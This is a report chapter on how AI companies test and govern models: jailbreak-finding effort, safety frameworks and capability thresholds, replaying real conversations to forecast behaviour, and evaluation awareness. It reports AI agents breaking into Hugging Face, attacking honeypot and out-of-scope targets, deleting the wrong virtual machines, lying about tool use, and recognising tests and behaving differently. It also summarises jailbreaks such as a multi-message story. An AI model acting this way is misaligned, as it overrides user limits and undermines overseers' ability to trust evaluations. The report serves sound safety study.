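There is some useful evidence that faults became harder to find, though it is descriptive rather than quantitative. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger while they worked together. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary user who tried it would probably have lost their account.

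For GPT-5, OpenAI did report the effort involved. In one campaign, 19 specialists spent about 380 hours producing 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, or about eight hours per report. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon, and it says its monitor would have blocked all three.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute doesn't name the systems, so these times may not apply to ChatGPT agent. They do show that outsiders can measure how hard a system is to jailbreak, and that the difficulty can rise quickly. But seven hours is still a day's work for an expert, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

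Making attackers spend a day finding a jailbreak provides more protection if OpenAI quickly discovers and blocks it. An attacker who needs the agent's help for two months would have to keep finding new jailbreaks without getting caught if OpenAI blocked each one within three days. If OpenAI doesn't notice, one jailbreak may be enough. OpenAI's argument for releasing the agent therefore relies heavily on how quickly it can detect misuse, and the main evidence it published on detection speed is the two-day test with its own red teamers.

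The critic is right that a list of repairs cannot show how secure a product is, but the repairs were still worth making because each one closed a route that others might have found. OpenAI could have answered the objection by running one more round of testing after the last patch, with a fixed number of hours and no changes by engineers, and publishing how long testers took to find the first successful attack. Automated attackers could make such measurements routine. OpenAI kept testing its safeguards after it released GPT-5.6 in 2026, and a company that does this could report how much computing time it takes to find each new jailbreak.

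## Changing policies and safety frameworks in the light of findings

A fix removes a fault from only one product. When the team behind the email assistant stops it from displaying links, the company's calendar assistant can still display them, and so can any assistant another team designs next year. If the company adopts a rule that no assistant may display links from a stranger's message, every team has to follow it, including engineers who never heard of the original finding.

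A rule is also harder to write. A rule about links might suit email but break a product that summarises web pages. The people writing a rule have to describe the harm in general terms, decide which products the rule covers, and give teams a way to test whether they comply. This is worth doing mainly for findings that are likely to recur in other products.

### From a finding to a rule

When a red team gets a chatbot to write hate speech, the company already has a definition of the harm, a test for it and a policy against it, so the finding usually leads only to a fix. Findings that fit no existing category take more work. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure harms people have already defined. When models gain new abilities, Microsoft's red team therefore helps define the new harms and build ways to measure them.

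Persuasion was one such case. The testers assured a model that nobody would be hurt, gave it a list of persuasion tactics, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This turned the model into an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The test showed that such a scam was possible, but didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

The team went further in its work on users in distress by writing guidelines with psychologists and other experts. The guidelines, still unfinished in January 2025, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, provide the information testers need to set up a realistic scenario, and list the possible effects on the user by severity. Later testers who have never worked with a psychologist can then apply some of what the psychologists taught the first team.

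The wellbeing chatbot can illustrate the whole route, with an invented rule at the end.

| Step | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot gave sleep tips to a bereaved user who had hinted at self-harm four messages earlier |
| Definition of the harm | Failing to act on a sign of danger from earlier in the conversation |
| Evaluation | Several hundred simulated conversations, with hints in different places, and harmless ones for comparison |
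| Policy line | Any product that discusses personal matters must offer help after such a sign |
| Threshold | If more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations fail, the product needs a second model that monitors whole conversations before it can launch |

A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. If the definition mentions only explicit statements about self-harm, the evaluation will leave out hints, and every product could pass while still having the original fault. The people who found the fault should therefore check the definition before anyone builds the evaluation from it.

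The red team's work may have contributed to the requirements for emotionally sensitive conversations in Microsoft's rewritten Responsible AI Standard, but the public accounts don't describe a connection.

OpenAI has documented more clearly how an incident led to an evaluation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been running and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra did so in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the incident, so the result is better evidence about this kind of break-in than about misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

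Most findings that change a company's rules lead to a revised policy or a new launch requirement. For example, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI made personality problems a reason to block a launch. Companies reserve the thresholds in their safety frameworks for much more severe harm.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a dangerous capability paired with the steps a company must take once a model has it. Companies set thresholds in advance because people judge a risk more fairly before they have a finished model to sell.

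Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) relies mainly on "critical capability levels". To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It then tests models for those abilities. Because a model can improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level.

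A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it reaches a critical level for misuse, Google writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before the model is released externally. Google's framework also recommends how well to protect the model from theft. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and another covers models that understand their situation and evade oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

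The results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) show the system in use under the previous version of the framework.

| Risk | Result | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally too little that was new or complete to help much | Not stated | Not reached |
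| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges, and none of 13 newer ones from start to finish | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but well below the alert threshold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Not stated | Not reached |

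The cyber result shows why an alert threshold is useful. The model reached the threshold on the older challenges, and its results on the harder ones suggested that it was still some way from the critical level. But the current framework lets Google respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also lets Google change a threshold that its own model has reached, so outsiders need to know when it does this and why.

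For the misuse levels, Google requires approval of its mitigations before external release, but not before internal use or further development. For the AI research and misalignment levels, it also requires approval before high-risk internal uses. METR's objection that models can be dangerous before launch therefore still partly applies.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two levels. To reach it, a model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack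 that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

Anthropic has moved away from this kind of trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie each threshold to required safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). The policy still has thresholds, including one for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

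### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Google says the threshold builds on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model would reach the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes settings and severe additional harm could reasonably result. A chatbot that talks one customer into a more expensive phone would not qualify, but one that could reliably change how people vote or treat an illness might, if someone used it on a large enough scale.

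Google marks the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially. For a model that reaches it, Google recommends protection from insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the strictest security, because it expects this harm to develop more slowly than some others and thinks society has ways to defend itself. This argument is stronger for a long influence campaign than for a false rumour spread the day before an election.

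Testing whether a model can change minds requires human participants, because its answers to a list of questions can't show this. When Google announced the threshold, a representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) published the method in March. Researchers first record each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups: one without AI, one with a model given no explicit instruction to steer them, and one with a model explicitly instructed to do so. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, observe what participants choose to do, and explain the experiment to them.

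The study measures efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds) and propensity (how readily it tries to manipulate them). A model with high efficacy and low propensity might be safe with ordinary users but dangerous if a propagandist used it. Training it not to manipulate would do little to stop a propagandist who could jailbreak it, so Google would also have to monitor for misuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people and the researchers count how many switch to a particular investment. If 100 switch after seeing material without AI, 120 with the uninstructed model and 180 with the instructed one, the instructed model's effect is 8 percentage points over the material without AI. If the previous model had persuaded 175 people under the same instructions, the new one would not be significantly more persuasive, although both would be far more persuasive than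 the material without AI.

Gemini 3 Pro, the first model Google tested against the threshold, showed this pattern. It beat the baseline without generative AI but did not significantly outperform earlier models. The comparison with earlier models suggests that the ability is not growing quickly, but it can't establish whether the model is dangerous, because Google defines the extra harm relative to a world without generative AI. It matters more that the model stayed below the alert threshold. The model card gives neither the size of the effect nor the value of that threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

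In experiments like these, researchers also can't ethically try to persuade participants to do something seriously harmful, so they have to infer from mild choices what a model could persuade people to do when the stakes are higher. Someone who moves pretend money after a short chat may be much harder to talk out of taking medicine, or may be easier to persuade after a month of daily conversations.

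OpenAI took the opposite course in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argued that the need for a response from society did not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part. OpenAI has a point about influence operations, which investigators can often recognise only from the behaviour of many accounts. But Google's experiments show that a company can measure at least one component of the risk before launch, namely a model's power to change someone's mind.

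### Do revisions follow evidence or convenience?

A company can revise its framework because it has learned something or because the old rule has become expensive. Often both are true.

OpenAI's changes of August 2026 have the clearest basis in evidence. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the breach at Hugging Face and Astra's test results led OpenAI to tighten its rules and announce a revision of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing that used tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model that escaped.

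The new rules took computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place. A company acting only for convenience would not have chosen these measures, although a public breach had also made it risky to do nothing.

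Anthropic's October 2024 revision is harder to judge. After a year under its first policy, the company reviewed its compliance and disclosed several lapses, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. In one, it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that the delay had produced better tests and that rushing would produce worse ones. The argument may be right, but missing the deadline by three days is a weak reason to double the interval.

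In another lapse, Anthropic's evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the required sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin to allow for further growth in the models. Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Changing this rule was easier to justify, because a company can't comply with a rule that requires a measurement it doesn't know how to make. But the change left Anthropic with rougher predictions in place of the margin it had promised.

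In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant yet.

The company justified the change partly by pointing to competitors. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The argument has some force, because if one developer stops while the others continue, the world gains little time and that developer may lose its influence over them.

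Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely take this view, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI developer worthless. He also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The critics have the better argument about the pledge itself. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The argument about competitors also isn't based on any finding about Anthropic's models or safeguards. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can't hold it to that because it isn't a commitment to pause.

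Better evidence supports replacing fixed triggers with written analyses of risk. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. A report can explain an uncertain case better than a yes or no can. But a company can keep the consequences of crossing a threshold even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed it, by treating the model as if it had, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and Astra.

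Whether anyone outside Anthropic checks the reports now matters a great deal. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for external review. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion may no longer hold for the next model, even if the safeguards are just as good. Anthropic's old policy was meant for that situation, because it specified in advance what the company had to do when a model became more capable. Under the new policy,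 Anthropic has to make a fresh argument, and reviewers have to be willing and able to reject it.

Google's April revision mostly tightened its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. It criticises the new governance section as thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability. Google's framework also lets reviewers consider whether rivals already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards. Like Anthropic's argument about the pause, this makes one company's safety rules depend on how careful its competitors are.

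Companies could make their motives for revising a safety policy or framework easier to assess by publishing the finding that prompted each revision and whether any current model would have failed the old rule. A company should have to explain more if it relaxes a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it than if no model is near the threshold.

### Legal duties to update frameworks and report incidents

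Some developers now also have legal reasons to maintain their frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is OpenAI's safety framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

OpenAI formally assesses this framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under the EU rules, it has also committed to checking at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new connections to other software increase the risk. The second condition would cover an email assistant that gains the ability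 to send mail, if its model is powerful enough for the rules to apply.

Google also commits to reviewing its framework every year, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is inadequate or that Google has failed to follow it. Each review must cover both whether the rules are suitable and whether Google followed them, since a company can comply fully with an unsuitable rule.

OpenAI describes an incident procedure that begins with reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff rate the severity, contain the harm and look for the root cause. If the law requires a report to the authorities, they send it by the legal deadline. OpenAI says it addresses root causes with longer-term solutions, but it holds a retrospective on the lessons only "if needed". A company that skipped the retrospective could repair the product and report the incident on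 time without considering whether its rules should change.

The legal document has already affected what OpenAI lists as a severe risk. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, a year after it removed persuasion from its own framework. It has set no capability levels for manipulation, and still argues that monitoring after launch will usually work better than testing a model beforehand.

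## How well tests before launch predict behaviour after it

If a wellbeing chatbot fails 1% of its test conversations, the people deciding whether to launch it need to know whether it will also fail about 1% of real ones. A test that doesn't predict the real failure rate may still help engineers find faults, but it gives reviewers little reason to approve or delay a release.

Safety test scores before launch often differ greatly from behaviour in use. On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts about harassment, GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers 21% of the time. In real use, it did so in about 0.063% of replies, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers.

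The rates of unacceptable answers in tests and in real use don't always rise and fall together, which makes the difference between them matter more. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable answer to the difficult test prompts about extremism, but in real use the rate of such answers rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

### Why tests mispredict

Tests can fail to predict behaviour because they leave out situations that users will create. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

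Test writers also choose hard prompts, which makes faults easier to find but distorts estimates of how common they are. In March 2026, OpenAI's tests showed GPT-5.3 Instant doing worse on self-harm than the previous version, but a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy after launch. The prompts may have exaggerated the decline, or the trial may have missed a rare problem.

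The third cause is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI reports that this has affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method meant to reduce all three problems. It works as follows:

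1. Software picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, acting as a grader, counts the known kinds. Their share of the replies is the forecast.
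5. After release, the same grader checks real replies, so the company can compare the forecast with the outcome.

Nobody has to imagine what users will ask, and the prompts look real because they are.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about tools. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore provide little evidence about, for example, an office assistant that reads contracts.

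The team registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. It filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and filed the second on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the researchers could not have adjusted either set to fit them. The main results use the second set. A launch review would have had only the first, and its advantage over forecasts from the difficult prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

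### How accurate the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 times. OpenAI's announcement says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger, and the worst GPT-5.4 forecast in the paper was wrong by a factor of 21.

This table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

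| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. For the last three behaviours, it predicted that the rates would fall, but they rose. A team using it to plan a wellbeing chatbot on GPT-5.4 would have expected emotional reliance to fall slightly, but it more than doubled.

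Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasting methods, one of which used the difficult prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score. When the researchers also counted smaller changes in forbidden content, the replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27 (59%). When they included behaviours that the prompts do not cover, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

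The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The replay did not beat this method overall. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 that changed substantially but only 3 of the 9 that did not. A team can't reserve the replay for behaviours that will change, because it doesn't know before launch which ones will. But copying the old rate can never predict a change. Reviewers should probably treat a large predicted rise as a reason to investigate before launch, and a predicted fall as weak reassurance.

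To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect replay the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict how users will change.

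In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported median replay errors of 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for behaviours such as deception. These figures measure how faithfully the software reproduced GPT-5.5, which was already in use, not how well OpenAI predicted GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since making them. It promised to prioritise such checks in future, but for now readers have to rely mostly on the GPT-5.4 results.

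### Finding a fault nobody had named

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI had no test for this behaviour because nobody had anticipated it.

Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations, with GPT-5.1 writing new replies, and their automated audit found calculator hacking. The older conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it in the new replies. The audit would therefore have revealed the fault before release if OpenAI had run it then.

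But the researchers already knew about the fault, which was fairly common, and they call the result "limited positive evidence" of what the audit can detect. The forecast for GPT-5.4 that was wrong by a factor of 21 was for the same behaviour, so a replay can reveal a fault without measuring it well.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly identified conventional tests 98.9% of the time or more. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were typical clues. Some real conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or doing homework.

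A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about oversight, such as how someone would grade its answer. These remarks appeared in 62–76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests but in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in the replay was close to the rate in real conversations.

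Models seem to be getting more aware of when they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalls an earlier model that remarked on a possible test in perhaps 1–2% of cases. With OpenAI's o3, some of the training meant to improve alignment at least doubled the model's awareness of tests, so a fix can make the next test less reliable.

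Replaying past tasks may not stop newer models from recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when a mixture of models did the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious faults than Sol. This suggests the awareness it expressed does not explain its better behaviour. But Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so it may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

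Astra expressed awareness of being tested much more often in Apollo's own tests, in 41.1% of samples and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the exercise is weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that in real security incidents, other developers' models overstepped after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated.

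### Extending the method to coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other systems, and giving an untested model access to those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another model simulate an agent's tools, writing a plausible response when the agent asks to read a file or query a server. Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by giving this model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. They then asked a judge model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the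 50% expected from guessing.

Before the release of GPT-5.6, the method indicated that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and ran its clean-up on those, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

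To assess Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI treats these results mainly as a guide to internal risk, because its engineers use agents differently from the way its customers do.

### What outsiders can predict

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide a close comparison.

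Public chat data is a much weaker predictor of agents' behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A small firm with its own product may be better off replaying its users' conversations, with their permission, when it considers switching to a new model.

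### Which risks still need red teaming

Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The replay would therefore have a less than 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, even with a perfect grader. A product with a billion conversations a month would have about 100 such failures each month. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in testing, the team would need to replay about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

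A random sample of requests can miss rare failures, which is acceptable if the failure is a spelling mistake but not if it is useful help with a biological weapon. Red teamers can look for such failures directly by writing requests that a random sample would probably not contain.

Rates in ordinary use can also hide how a model behaves under unusual pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol received serious flags in 0.135% of the replayed coding tasks, but it attacked forbidden targets in more than half of the honeypot tests that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. A team about to give the model very difficult hacking tasks would see the risk only in the honeypot results.

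Red teams are also needed to test deliberate attacks, because attackers will adapt to the new model in ways that can't be predicted from old conversations. They are needed for new features too. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT operate a computer, it had no ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which users had asked for that. Because the method replays only one reply, it can also miss harm that develops over several exchanges with the new model. OpenAI's early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but a team making a companion chatbot should still test long conversations.

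### The conflicting verdicts on GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Microsoft said its red team had found "one of the strongest AI safety profiles among prior OpenAI models". The tests covered attacks such as writing malware and automating fraud. OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Within days, two security firms published much less favourable results, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025).

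One of them, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with three sets of standing instructions. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) gives these overall scores out of 100.

| Standing instructions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 |
| Basic safety instructions | 57 | 81 |
| SPLX's own instructions | 55 | 97 |

SPLX called GPT-5 without instructions "nearly unusable" for businesses. That warning is useful to developers who plan to connect the bare model to a product, but it does not describe ChatGPT, which has instructions and other safeguards. Part of the score also depended on whether the model refused tasks outside its business role, and a model without instructions has no such role. Some results are hard to explain, such as the fall in GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52 when SPLX added basic safety instructions. This raises doubts about how reliably the test measures security.

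The other firm, NeuralTrust, attacked gpt-5-chat, one of several GPT-5 models. SecurityWeek reported that the firm obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail by developing a story over several messages. This showed that the attack could work, but not how often. Asked about SPLX's research, OpenAI cited StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. OpenAI later replaced its jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with one that used multi-message attacks, so NeuralTrust had found a real gap in the earlier test.

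Both firms sell protection for AI systems. SPLX's report recommends the company's own products and ends by offering a free scan. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells products built on OpenAI's models. Each party therefore had reason to publicise the tests that suited it, though this does not make the findings false.

The verdicts can all be accurate because the testers used different attacks and set up the model differently. None of the verdicts predicted how often ordinary users would encounter harm. Williams and colleagues later measured this for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and found rates from 0.1 to 69 per 100,000 replies across nine kinds of forbidden content. They did not measure GPT-4o, the model GPT-5 replaced, so their figures cannot show whether GPT-5 was safer.

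## Whether assessment before launch reduces later incidents

Even if an assessment accurately predicts a product's failures, it does not reduce incidents unless the company acts on the findings. To find out whether assessment reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare the incident rates of similar products that received different amounts of assessment before launch, and adjust for how much people used each one.

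Suppose a chatbot that had two weeks of red teaming causes 40 incidents in 10 million conversations, and a similar one that had two days causes 15 in 1 million. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 4 per million conversations compared with 15. This would not prove that the longer testing caused the lower rate, because the company that paid for two weeks of testing might also have better engineers.

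It is much easier to show that testing finds faults and that companies then fix them than to show that later incidents fall as a result. OpenAI, for example, patched seven universal jailbreaks found in testing ChatGPT agent. But such fixes may not reduce incidents, because ordinary users might never have run into the faults that testers found, and attackers can exploit faults that testers missed, such as the two vulnerabilities that government experts found in ChatGPT agent after its release. A good test result may also encourage a company to give its product more access to people's data than it otherwise would.

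No published study appears to compare incident rates with and without assessment before launch for chatbots, agents or other general-purpose AI products. Research on red teaming mostly examines how people do it. Ren and colleagues, who interviewed red-team workers in China, cite a survey in which 98% of the leading experts on advanced AI who responded agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. These experts relied on judgement because they also lacked comparative incident rates.

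### Recalls of AI medical devices

The closest evidence comes from medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of which are for radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, in which a company withdraws or corrects a device, so researchers can count the products that had no recall as well as those that did. This is hard to do for chatbots. Most of these devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but usually doesn't require testing on patients.

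Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 events. About 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that many of the faults were present at launch and that better testing might have found them. The early share is probably somewhat too high, though, because some devices had been cleared too recently for late recalls to have happened.

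After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of similar devices without it.

The letter also gives the number of recalls per device by type of validation, and these figures are easy to misread.

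| Reported validation | Average recalls per device |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| Tests on existing patient data | 1.9 |
| A trial that followed new patients | 2.0 |

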